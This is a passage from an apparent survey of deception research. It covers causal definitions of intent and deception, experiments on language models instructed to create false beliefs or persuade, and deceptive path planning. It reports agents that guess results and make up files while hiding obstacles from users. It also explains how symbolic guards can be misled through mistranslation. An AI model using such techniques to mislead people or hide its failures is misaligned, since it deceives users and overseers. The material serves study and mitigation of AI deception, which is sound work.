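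In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He knows the fire will destroy the car but doesn't intend to destroy it, because he would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The test counts means as intended, as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans first, but it would skip that step if the beans were already there, so it intends to get them. Similarly, Anne intends Sally to have a false belief if she would leave the marble alone when Sally was going to be wrong about where it is anyway. She would leave it alone if she wanted Sally fooled or wanted time to herself, but would still move it if she were tidying up.

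Ward, MacDermott and colleagues refine the test for intent in two ways. First, an agent can act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and no single reason would be enough. The test therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if they would happen anyway, would together make not giving just as good. This set excludes the charity's newsletter, which she also receives. Second, intent can depend on circumstances. A spy signals to submarines to lure them into a minefield. If a signal gets lost and a submarine heads for the mines by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened without the signal.

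### Testing a definition of deception

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use a test of this kind to define deception. A structural causal game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what and what each player observes. In such a game, S deceives T about a statement φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
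2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

They define belief by behaviour, which avoids claims about what goes on inside a machine. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false.

Their main example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). The table assumes that T attacks only when S retreats.

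| S's policy | S's payoff if strong | S's payoff if weak | S's average | T's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend only if strong | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

S does better by always defending. T has no reason to change its policy either, since nine out of ten defenders really are strong. When S is weak, T leaves it alone as though it were strong but would have attacked had it known the truth, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S intends this decision, because if T were never going to attack, S could safely retreat when weak. S defends whatever its type, so by the behavioural test it does not believe that it is strong, and all three conditions hold.

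The definition must also exclude people who mislead by accident. In one example, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time mistakenly calls a ball in when it was out. The player forms a false belief, but the umpire shares it, so condition 3 fails. In another, one submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another, but noise garbles the message. The sender wanted the receiver to avoid the mines, not to make the decision it made, so condition 1 fails.

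The definition can also count a sincere speaker as a deceiver. Suppose a car dealer calls a car safe and mistakenly believes that it is, but would have called it safe in any case. His behaviour doesn't depend on whether the car is safe, so by the behavioural test he has no belief about its safety, and condition 3 holds. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

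Condition 1 is also loose, because it mentions T's decision but not T's belief. Suppose Anne wants Sally to leave the room and truthfully tells her that her mother is at the door. Sally wrongly concludes that there is cake, and would have stayed if she had known there was none. Anne intended Sally to leave, Sally has a false belief, and Anne does not share it, so Anne counts as having deceived Sally about there being cake, even though Anne never thought about cake. The test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* avoids this if we apply it to Sally's belief, because it uses Anne's own picture of the situation, in which her remark has no effect on what Sally believes about cake.

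A definition that treats belief as all or nothing also excludes attempts that fall short. The guard who went from 15% to 41% still watched the left door, so by the behavioural test he never believed "right" and nobody deceived him. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli mention that a continuous measure might be more precise.

### A planner that must not deceive

Once deception is defined, one can try to train S not to deceive. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compares two ways to do this. The first removes the arrow from S's decision to T's decision during training, so S learns as if its actions could not influence T. The second, called shielding, checks each improved policy against the definition and accepts it only if it is not deceptive.

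Both methods made S honest in the war game. In another game, S sees a number from 0 to 2 and reports one to T, who bets on it. S usually profits when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet, and an unconstrained S then lies. With shielding, S learned to report truthfully every time. With the arrow removed, S learned nothing, because influencing T was its only way to gain. A rule against influence excludes teaching and honest persuasion as well as deception.

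Shielding has its own limitations. It must start from a policy already known to be honest. It also tests every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games, and it has the faults of whatever definition it enforces.

An epistemic planner could follow similar rules. It could drop every action that counts as a lie, reject any plan that gives someone a new false belief, or reject only plans in which the false belief is a goal or a means. To apply the last rule, the planner could ask whether it would still choose the plan if the listener were going to be wrong anyway. The rules have different effects:

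| Plan | No lies | No new false beliefs | No false beliefs as goal or means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has seen tails and says "heads" to fool B | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Anne moves the marble to fool Sally | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Someone tells a mistrustful listener the truth so that he believes the opposite | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Anne tidies the marble away while Sally is out | allowed | excluded | allowed |
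| Someone reads a fairy tale aloud to a listener who knows it is fiction | excluded | allowed | allowed |

The rule against new false beliefs is the simplest to check, because the planner only has to compare people's beliefs with the facts after each action. It is also the most restrictive. Under it, a household robot could not put anything away while its owner was out. If the rule covers beliefs about beliefs, nobody could look something up unobserved, because others would still think that person didn't know it.

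A milder version would allow false beliefs during the plan as long as none remained at the end, so Anne could tidy up and then tell Sally. This would require a model of listeners who can change their minds, which the plain product update does not provide. Planning in S5 would not solve the problem either, because an S5 planner can't detect that it has caused a false belief.

All three rules exclude some plans that many people would welcome. Christian gives the examples of an assistant that lies to keep a surprise party secret and a program that asks a suspected criminal to wait, supposedly for a credit card check, while it alerts the police.

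### When people accept a machine's lie

Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, study cases in which deception would help a team. In their earlier work, a robot explains a plan by correcting a person's picture of the situation until the plan makes sense to both. The corrections always agree with what the robot believes. Without that requirement, the robot could choose a false explanation because it was shorter.

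They asked people recruited online to imagine searching a building for victims after an earthquake. In one group, 49 people judged their own behaviour towards a human teammate. In another, 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human, and in the last, 48 judged their own behaviour towards a robot. The scenarios included:

- Telling a teammate that an area has already been searched, when it has not, so that the teammate goes elsewhere.
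- Explaining a roundabout route by saying that one door is blocked, when the real reason is rubble in several places.
- Blocking a teammate's way so that the teammate has to open a locked door that the participant also needs.

People were split for and against the false report about the searched area, whoever the teammate was. They were more willing to accept the false explanation of the route, and about 60% approved when the listener was a robot. When told that the teammate would find out later, people no longer approved unless the teammate was a robot. They were divided over blocking the way when both teammates were human, but about 60% approved of doing it to a robot.

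Across all the scenarios, people judged a robot that misled a human almost exactly as another group judged themselves misleading a human. The comparison is imperfect because only the second group judged their own actions. Also, the question about blocking the way was whether it was fine "to provide this untrue information", although nobody in that scenario says anything.

The most popular option was to say, truthfully, that the left and right halves of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map, though this had played no part in the choice of route. Only 15% objected to giving this explanation to a human teammate, and support was even higher when a robot gave or received it. It leaves the teammate with correct beliefs about the building. But a teammate who thinks it was the reason for the route has a false belief about the speaker's reasoning, so a planner that had to avoid creating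 any false belief might have to reject this explanation too.

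## Language models set to create false beliefs

The planners described so far need the actions, observers and goal written in a formal language, but a language model can take the same problem in English. Researchers have mostly tested such models the way psychologists test children. The model reads a story in which Sally doesn't see her marble being moved, then answers a question about where she thinks it is. This only requires the model to work out how given events affect Sally's beliefs, whereas deceiving her requires it to find events that would give her a false belief.

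A correct answer to a theory-of-mind task may not depend on anything specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components in the model Qwen2.5-14B that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. An outdated photograph differs from the world in the same way as an outdated belief. They conclude that such general mechanisms contribute to the model's answers, but leave open whether it also has mechanisms specific to beliefs. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) tests inference and action separately, and reports strong belief inference without optimal planning.

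### Moving people and objects

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a list of beliefs to bring about and let them act. A model has six actions:

- bring a character, or itself, into a room
- take a character out of a room, to a place where they see nothing
- put an object in a container
- take an object out of a container
- move an object to another room
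- change a property of an object, such as the charge of a laptop

People see everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing elsewhere. They can't see inside a container, so they know what it holds only if they saw the object go in. Nobody speaks, so a model cannot lie. A program tracks what everyone believes.

The instructions for human participants include an example. Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room, while it is really in the reception. The solution has three steps:

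1. Bring the laptop and Olivia into the break room.
2. Send her on to the cafeteria.
3. Carry the laptop to the reception.

If the last two steps change places, Olivia sees the laptop go and the plan fails.

Some goals concern beliefs about beliefs. For example, a goal might require that the laptop end up in the break room, that Liam believe it is in the lobby, and that Olivia believe that Liam believes it is in the break room. The following plan achieves this, though some of its steps take several actions.

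| Step | Laptop | Liam believes it is in the | Olivia believes that Liam believes it is in the |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bring everyone and the laptop to the break room | break room | break room | break room |
| 2. Take Olivia out | break room | break room | break room |
| 3. Bring the laptop and Liam to the lobby | lobby | lobby | break room |
| 4. Take Liam out | lobby | lobby | break room |
| 5. Return the laptop to the break room | break room | lobby | break room |

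Olivia has a true belief about the laptop but a false belief about Liam. The laptop has to be moved away and then back, so a model that only tries to move it closer to its final position will not find this plan.

Slater and colleagues built their goals from 24 basic ones. Each combines one of six patterns of true and false belief, up to second order, with one of four subjects: an object's room, a person's room, an object's container or an object's property. They used all 24, plus 64 combinations of two and 32 combinations of three, for a total of 120 goals. They placed each goal in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception), which gave 600 tasks. Of these, 440 require at least one false belief.

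### Acting and answering

Six models attempted every task. The researchers also recruited 40 people online, who each did 15 tasks by dragging pictures of people and objects around a screen. All 40 had first passed two practice tasks about simple false beliefs.

Each task also had a question-and-answer version, which only the models took. The model read a story in which the same goal is reached and had to correctly answer a question about each part of the goal. The percentages below for true beliefs and for people follow from the variances and differences that Slater and colleagues report.

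| | True-belief goals achieved (of 160) | False-belief goals achieved (of 440) | False-belief question sets passed (of 440) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 350 (80%) | 338 (77%) |
| People | 89% | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 209 (48%) | 355 (81%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 160 (36%) | 356 (81%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 148 (34%) | 370 (84%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 1 (0.2%) | 44 (10%) |
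| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0 | 32 (7%) |

False beliefs are harder to produce because the model has to hide something. It can give Olivia a true belief by doing everything in front of her, but to give her a false one, it must show her one thing, get her away before it changes, and make sure nothing she sees later corrects her. Slater and colleagues argue that their true-belief goals also require theory of mind, since a character has to witness the right events. The results for the two Haiku models cast some doubt on this. Both did about as well as people on true beliefs but almost never produced a false one, so many of the true-belief goals probably require little attention to who sees what.

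The researchers take the difference as a good sign for AI safety, because models may be better at honest tasks than at deceptive ones. But they note that it is much smaller for GPT-5 than for people. The difference may only reflect how hard the tasks are for a given model.

The three models in the middle of the table could usually say how the events of a story had changed people's beliefs, but they produced those beliefs less than half the time. GPT-5 was about equally good at both. Oddly, it achieved the goal almost as often in tasks whose questions it failed (74 of 102, or 73%) as in tasks whose questions it passed (82%). Slater and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but suggest that models trained to work as agents may handle a problem better when they have to act on it. It may also help that an agent can choose a simple route to the goal, whereas a reader has to follow whatever story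 it is given. With still larger goals, made of four or five basic ones, GPT-5 achieved 140 of 240 and passed the questions for 166, so acting was no longer easier.

They also conclude that models are more sensitive to the setting than people are. On false-belief tasks, the standard deviation of success rates across the five settings was about four percentage points for GPT-5 and about two for people. This comparison is weak evidence because, with only 88 such tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of four points. A regression that pooled all the models did find somewhat lower success at the wedding reception and higher success in the hotel.

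The characters make the task easier because they go wherever the model sends them, never come back on their own, and never get suspicious when someone moves their laptop. Löwe and colleagues would call this the absolute version of the planning problem, in which the planner also controls the victim. The model is also given goals without any reason for wanting them. Real deception would lack these simplifications, and Slater and colleagues accept that their results don't show how a model would cope. However, the newest model in the test dates from September 2025 and developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores probably understate what current models can do in this environment.

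### Misleading someone with true statements

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied a game called MindGames. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three proposals and can influence the target only through conversation. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. The rules prevent the persuader from saying anything false.

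Telling the whole truth does not work either. Suppose the target dislikes fast development and prefers proposal C. The persuader reveals that A will slow development and that C will speed it up, and the target switches to A. If the persuader had added that B also slows development and increases public trust, which the target likes, the target would have chosen B. The target therefore wrongly believes that A suits it best, although it has heard only true statements.

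The target is a program that takes every statement at face value. It states what it knows and wants only if the persuader asks. The persuader can see this information from the start in the "revealed" condition but has to ask for it in the "hidden" condition.

When the target's mind was hidden, 124 people succeeded in 29% of about 200 games. OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than chance, which the researchers generously set at 10%. They report that o1-preview scored 11 percentage points below people, which implies an 18% success rate, but another comparison in the paper implies 10%. When the target's mind was revealed, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%.

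The model failed mainly because it didn't ask questions. It revealed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. Moore and colleagues conclude that such models lack the causal understanding of other minds that people use. But one of their variations suggests a narrower fault, because o1-preview won 80% of 20 games when it had to choose explicitly between asking and telling at each turn. It could use the answers once it was prompted to get them.

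In a follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the later model o3 and then replaced the program with human targets. Some played a role with assigned preferences, and others acted on their own opinions.

| Target | Persuader | Mind hidden | Mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | people | 29% | 22% |
| | o3 | 6% | 65% |
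| People with assigned preferences | people | 34% | 35% |
| | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own opinions | people | 37% | 54% |
| | o3 | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 failed in the same way as its predecessor. Against people, it did at least as well as human persuaders, although its lead in the hidden condition was too small to be statistically reliable. The 94% comes from only 18 games. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3 asked 0.4 questions per game, and Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games. Human targets volunteered what they wanted to know, and when two proposals looked equally good, they may have chosen the persuader's as a favour, whereas the program kept its original choice.

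A model can therefore change someone's mind without working out what that person believes. This matters when a deceiver's plan depends on one particular false belief. Flooding a guard with information might persuade him to leave his post, but it won't reliably make him watch the right-hand door.

The tasks with Olivia and Liam are fully revealed, in MindGames' terms, because the model arranges everything the characters see and never has to find out what they believe. GPT-5's 80% therefore resembles o3's success with a revealed mind and is little evidence of how GPT-5 would do with a hidden one. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that GPT-5 can also learn about a mind it can't see. In that study, GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned about their opponent to different depths. It adapted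 to each program and did better than people. But it had 40 rounds to study each program, and a deceiver may get only one attempt.

### Simulating other minds in Minecraft

One way to help a model keep track of agents' beliefs is to represent those beliefs explicitly. *BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) describes a system that does this in the video game Minecraft. Alongside the real scene, the system builds a separate copy for each agent that contains what the agent believes. Copies can contain further copies, so one can represent what Anne thinks Sally believes. The system updates each agent's copy only with what that agent sees.

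The software can also disconnect a copy from the real scene, let agents act in it, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Anne could use this to rehearse a trick and check the copy that represents Sally's beliefs before touching the marble. Sagara and colleagues tested only prediction. An observer in the scene watched a version of the Sally-Anne story with a diamond and two boxes. GPT-4o then generated Sally's next action from the copy that represented her beliefs, and correctly predicted which box she would open.

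In one version, Sally can see the diamond move, but the observer does not know where she is standing. The observer's copy then shows her believing that the diamond is still in the first box, though a careful observer would be unsure. Each copy holds one state of affairs, so it has no obvious way to represent "she may or may not have seen", which a Kripke model represents with two arrows. A deceiver who relied on such a copy would be too confident that the trick had worked.

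Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, had models that can process images play Among Us in Minecraft. Two of the eight players are impostors, who must kill the others without being found out. The other players carry out small missions and vote on whom to throw out. Across 12 models and 1,152 matches, the best model won 71% of its matches as impostor and the worst won 36.5%.

The three most successful models pretended to do missions 12.6 times per match, and the three least successful did so 1.9 times. With only six models compared, this is weak evidence that acting innocent helps models win. In another 192 matches, played by two models, pretending to do missions had almost no correlation with winning. Killing only when no witness could see, which like Anne's method depends on who is watching, was among the behaviours most closely linked to success (a correlation of 0.43).

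Besides images, the models received a written record of where each player had last been. With only a first-person view, impostors killed nobody in ten matches. Ahn and colleagues caution that some of what they count as deception may just be good play.

### Being able to deceive and being inclined to

All these models had instructions to create a false belief, or a role that required it. They may not do the same unprompted, and Slater and colleagues say their results give no evidence about when a model would pursue such a goal. Tests of whether models are inclined to deceive have to leave the deception out of the instructions.

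*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that each contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool. The models typically guessed results, used a different source or made up files, and did not tell the user about the problem or what they had done. Changing the instructions to discourage this behavior reduced it only a little.

Under van Ditmarsch's definitions, an agent that guesses a result and reports it as a finding is bluffing, because it has no view on whether the result is true. An agent that presents an invented file as the one it was supposed to download is lying if it has kept track of where the file came from. Researchers can only tell these cases apart if they know what the model took to be true. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that also looks for made-up tool results, defines deception as goal-directed and requires a mismatch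 with either the information the agent has or the real state of its environment. A mismatch with the environment alone could also be an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this by checking what the model knows before counting a false statement as a lie. It also separates lies the model was told to tell from those it came up with itself.

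Even a verified lie doesn't show that the model planned the listener's false belief. A user who receives an invented file will believe that the download worked, but the agent may have produced the file only because the task called for one. The test of intent in *The Reasons that Agents Act* is whether the agent would still have produced the file if the user were going to believe this anyway. So a model can have a strong tendency to mislead but little skill at it. GPT-5's results with Olivia and Liam show that it is skilled at misleading when instructed to, but not how strongly it tends to mislead.

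### Combining language models with epistemic logic

Language models read English well but can lose track of who believes what. Programs for epistemic logic have the opposite strengths, so several groups have combined the two. Sileo and Lernould (2023) used dynamic epistemic logic in *MindGames* (unrelated to the persuasion game) to generate reasoning problems whose correct answers are certain. Many of the models they tested, including some with over a hundred billion parameters, did no better than guessing, though GPT-4 did better.

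In *ToM-LM*, Tang and Belle (2024) used a language model to translate these problems into formulas and left the reasoning to SMCDEL, a program that checks whether a formula of epistemic logic holds. They tested this method on 200 problems with GPT-3.5.

| Method | Without extra training | After training on 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 58% | 76% |
| The model translates and SMCDEL answers | 49% | 91% |

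Without the extra training, translation made matters worse, partly because 22% of the formulas would not run.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *DEL-ToM*, kept the reasoning in the language model and used logic to train a second model as a judge. A simulator applied the product update to 20,000 stories to compute the correct belief after every event. The judge learned from these examples to score each step of an argument. A small model then wrote up to 1,024 arguments per question, and the judge's scores determined which answer was accepted. The accuracy of Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters rose from 47% to 81%. Those figures use whichever of four ways of combining the scores worked best, which biases them in the method's favour. Taking the most common answer didn't help, so the improvement came from the judge, not the extra attempts.

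Later systems divide the work differently. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) introduces PDDL-MIND, in which a language model turns a story into planning actions, a program works out the state after each one, and the model uses that record to answer questions about beliefs. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) trains a network to read a story and estimate who saw which event, then builds the belief arrows from those estimates. This could spare modellers a tedious job, because planning languages such as mA\* require them to specify who observes each action.

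These systems answer questions but don't search for plans to deceive. Adding that search looks like a small step, at least for simple settings. Olivia's building has six kinds of action, a clear rule about who sees what, and beliefs no deeper than second order. A planner like that of Muise and colleagues could probably search for a plan there directly, with a language model translating the request. Slater and colleagues compared their models only with people, so it is unclear how far GPT-5 falls short of such a planner.

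The same combination could restrain a model. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) translates an agent's stated beliefs into logical rules, checks them with the solver Clingo and gives the agent up to three attempts to remove contradictions. This would not protect Sally, because her false belief about the marble is consistent. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) comes closer to protecting her. A language model proposes actions, and a symbolic guard with access to an epistemic state allows or blocks each one. In principle, such a guard could reject any action that would leave someone with a false belief.

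The guard would still depend on the translation. Of Tang and Belle's translated problems, 5.5% produced formulas that did not run, which a guard would detect. Another 3.5% ran and gave the wrong answer. If a formula wrongly recorded Sally as in the room, the guard would infer that she had seen the marble move and allow Anne's action.

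## False beliefs compared with hiding a goal by choice of path

Sally ends up with a false belief because she doesn't see the marble move. A robber can watch every turn a cash van takes, but the driver can still choose a route that misleads the robber about where the van is going. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines this task as finding a path on which an observer is least likely to identify the destination before the traveller gets there. In the paper's example, a convoy takes a VIP to one of five places while someone waits to send an assassin to the right one.

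To plan such a route, the driver needs a model of how the robber would interpret it. Researchers use a goal recogniser as this model, a procedure that assigns probabilities to a traveller's possible goals from the actions seen so far.

### A van and two banks

Recognisers in this field usually assume that travellers don't waste effort. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, build on a method that Ramirez and Geffner published in 2009 and 2010. In that method, the more effort a route would add to the least-effort trip to a goal, the less likely that goal is.

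Suppose the van leaves its depot for the west bank, and the robber thinks it is equally likely to be going to the east bank. The streets form a grid, so the van can turn at any corner.

```
   west bank ---- 3 blocks ---- + ---- 3 blocks ---- east bank
    (real)                      |                     (decoy)
                             6 blocks
                                |
                              depot
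```

Either bank is nine blocks from the depot. For each bank g, the recogniser computes how many blocks the route so far has added:

extra(g) = blocks driven + shortest distance from here to g − shortest distance from the depot to g

P(g) = exp(−β × extra(g)) / (the sum of this term over all the goals)

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) uses a rule of this form as a benchmark. β measures how efficient the observer expects the traveller to be, and here it is 1.

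The van drives one block east. It is now eight blocks from the east bank, so a trip there would still take nine blocks in total, and the extra is 0. It is ten blocks from the west bank, so a trip there would take eleven, and the extra is 2.

P(east) = exp(−0) / (exp(−0) + exp(−2)) = 1 / 1.135 ≈ 0.88

Ramirez and Geffner's formula uses slightly different weights and would give 0.81. Masters and Sardina (2019) point out a flaw in it in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*. When the traveller goes round in circles, the formula raises the probability of the goal it already ranks as most likely. With the exponential weights, a loop adds the same number of blocks for every goal, so the probabilities don't change.

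The blocks driven so far cancel for the same reason. The probabilities depend only on the starting point and the present location, so a planner can work them out for every corner before the van sets off. Masters and Sardina suggest that airport security could use this to assess a passenger from one sighting, without tracking earlier stops at the newsagent and the coffee bar.

Here are three routes to the west bank.

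| Route | Length in blocks | Probability the recogniser gives to the east bank |
|---|---|---|
| Straight: 6 north, 3 west | 9 | 0.50 for six blocks |
| Feint: 1 east, 6 north, 4 west | 11 | 0.88 for seven blocks |
| Detour: 3 east, 6 north, 6 west | 15 | rises to 0.998, and stays above 0.50 for eleven blocks |

All three pass through the corner midway between the banks, where the probabilities are equal. After that, the west bank is always the likelier one. Masters and Sardina call this corner the last deceptive point and show how to find its distance from the real goal. Let a be the distance from the start to the real goal, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the two goals. At a point between the goals, r from the real one, the extras are equal when r − a = (c − r) − b, so

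r = (c + a − b) / 2 = (6 + 9 − 9) / 2 = 3

With several decoys, the smallest r applies. Once the van is closer than that distance to its destination, no route, however long, can make this recogniser rank a decoy above the true destination.

Masters and Sardina tested their strategies on 50 problems set on maps from video games. The shortest paths had an average length of 216. Going to a decoy first raised this to 375, while a search that avoided every location where the recogniser would rate the real goal most likely raised it only to 249. Both strategies hid the real goal at every point tested outside the final radius. The detour would be less likely to fool a person, because a van that drives past the east bank without stopping is clearly not going there. The recogniser uses only the van's current location, so it still rates the east bank as more likely until the van is halfway back.

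### Unsure or mistaken

On the straight route, the robber is at first unsure of the destination and then right about it, so he never has a false belief. Masters and Sardina still call the first six blocks deceptive, because they count every step as deceptive unless the real goal is strictly more likely than every other goal. The feint and the detour combine dissimulation with simulation, as the magician does with her coin, because they hide the real goal and make a decoy look more likely.

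In *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (2023), Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues object that an observer who correctly thinks the real goal is one of several has not been deceived. They call an action truthful if it could be the first step of an optimal plan from the current state to the real goal, and deceptive otherwise. This definition doesn't use a goal recogniser, so it doesn't require guessing which one the observer uses.

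By this definition, the straight route contains no deception, and the feint contains one deceptive action, the block east. The six blocks north that follow count as truthful because the van has to go north anyway, even though the recogniser gives the wrong bank a probability of 0.88 throughout. The definition therefore measures how many moves create a false impression, not how long the impression lasts.

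Price and colleagues also score plans by dividing the share of actions that are deceptive by the share of the plan's cost that is due to deception. The feint scores (1/11) / (2/11) and the detour scores (3/15) / (6/15), which both equal one half. On a grid without diagonal moves, every block in a wrong direction adds two blocks to the journey, so any route with a deceptive move gets the same score. One half is also the highest average they report for grid navigation.

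Their methods apply to planning in general, including stacking blocks to spell words and delivering parcels by truck and aeroplane. One method uses landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. The planner first achieves the decoy that shares the most landmarks with the real goal. In the parcel problems, a recogniser failed to rank the real goal first for 90% of the length of these plans, compared with 44% for the shortest plans, but they took 22 actions instead of 14. On the grid, the figure was 72% even for the shortest plans, which contained no actions that Price and colleagues would call deceptive.

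Whether the driver should leave the robber unsure or mistaken depends on what the robber can do. If the robber has only one gang to send and no idea which bank the driver is heading for, he will guess right half the time. If he wrongly believes it is the east bank, he will send the gang there. But the feint works only if he assumes the driver is going where the route suggests. If he knows that this driver likes to feint, he will take a block driven east as a sign that the driver is going to the west bank, just as the guard worked out the correct door from a known enemy's tip.

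The straight route doesn't have this weakness, because the driver could take the same six blocks north to either bank. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) gives a way to find such plans, which it calls k-ambiguous, meaning that what the observer sees stays consistent with k different goals.

A planner's objective must specify which of the two results to produce. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) presents a planner that chooses actions to keep the observer's uncertainty high, measured by Shannon entropy. The straight route leaves the robber with one bit of uncertainty and the feint leaves about half a bit, so this planner would choose the straight route even if both routes were the same length.

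Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, let the user choose. Their planner minimises the total of a penalty over the whole route:

- For exaggeration, which means pretending to head for a decoy, the penalty at each location is 1 + P(real goal) − P(likeliest decoy).
- For ambiguity, it is the sum of the differences between the probabilities of the goals.

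With the probabilities above, the exaggeration penalty is 1 at each corner on the way north along the straight route and 0.24 on the feint. The ambiguity penalty is zero on the straight route and positive on the feint.

Savas and colleagues allow for actions with uncertain results, such as drives of unpredictable duration. In a case study on Manhattan's road network, the planner had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. With a limit of 40 minutes, it chose a route that first seemed to lead to the decoy. With a limit of 30 minutes, it chose a shortest route.

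They also tested exaggerated routes on 320 participants, and these routes led to wrong guesses about ten times as often as the shortest route did. In another study, with 240 participants and four possible goals, the route through the decoy nearest the real goal was the shortest route, so Masters and Sardina's simple strategy did not hide the goal. A planner that tracked the observer's predictions did better.

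This assumes that the planner knows the observer's initial probabilities, cost function and expectations about efficiency. The expected efficiency matters greatly. If β were 0.1, the feint would raise the observer's probability for the east bank only to 0.55. Savas and colleagues find that when an observer expects nearly random movement, the planner takes the shortest route instead of trying to deceive.

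### The van as an epistemic planning problem

We can model the scene as an epistemic planning problem with two agents, the driver and the robber, r. Let e mean "the van is going to the east bank". We can treat the destination as an ordinary fact, although it is really an intention. The initial state has two worlds, one where e is true and the actual one where e is false. The driver knows which is actual, and the robber considers both possible.

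The block east needs an event model with two events, both of which move the van.

| Event | Precondition | Driver's arrow leads to | Robber's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| feint (actual) | ¬e | feint | honest move |
| honest move | e | honest move | honest move |

This is the pattern of an outsider's lie to a credulous listener. After the update, the robber's only arrow leads to the world where the van is going east, so the state satisfies ¬e ∧ B_r e ∧ ¬B_r ¬e. Driving one block north is a single event without a precondition, so it rules nothing out and leaves the robber unsure whether the van is going east (¬B_r e ∧ ¬B_r ¬e). A whole route is a series of such events, and the robber sees each one.

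However, the translation loses the recogniser, which computes from the map that a block east points to the east bank, and would recompute this if a road were closed. In the event model, the modeller wrote that link into the precondition.

The turn back towards the west causes another problem. The robber may take it as an honest move towards the west bank, which has precondition ¬e, but he now considers only e possible. The plain product update then removes his last arrow, as it did when Sally looked in the basket. The recogniser avoids this because a weight of exp(−2) is small but not zero. As the van drives back past the midpoint, the probability of the east bank falls from 0.88 to 0.50 and then to 0.12. An epistemic model could achieve something similar by ranking feints as less plausible than honest moves without excluding them.

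The goal formula also applies to the wrong moment. An epistemic plan succeeds if the formula holds at the end, when the robber can see the van outside the west bank. A path planner assumes that the robber will learn the destination when the van arrives, and tries to delay that discovery. The epistemic problem could get the same effect by ending while the van is still heading north, or by including in its goal a lasting result of the false belief, such as the gang waiting at the east bank.

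### What each approach can express

| | Epistemic planning | Deceptive path planning |
|---|---|---|
| What the belief is about | any fact, or another agent's belief | usually the traveller's goal |
| Depth of belief | as deep as the planner allows | one level |
| How the observer updates | by rules in the event model | by comparing the route with the cheapest ones |
| Success | a formula holds at the end of the plan | the goal stays hidden for as much of the route as possible |
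| What the planner must know about the observer | existing beliefs, what the observer notices, and how the observer revises beliefs | possible goals, initial probabilities, costs, and expected efficiency |

The cost-based recogniser cannot represent a lie, because it has no rule for what words mean or whether to trust them. Suppose the driver announces over an open radio channel that the van is going to the east bank. If the recogniser counts the announcement as an action, the announcement adds the same cost for both banks. The added costs cancel out, so the probabilities stay at 50-50.

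Private events have no equivalent in goal recognition either. If the driver hands the money to a motorcyclist in a tunnel, an epistemic model can represent a robber who is certain that nothing happened there. Goal recognisers can work with incomplete observations, but a gap only leaves them with less evidence and doesn't create a belief that nothing happened.

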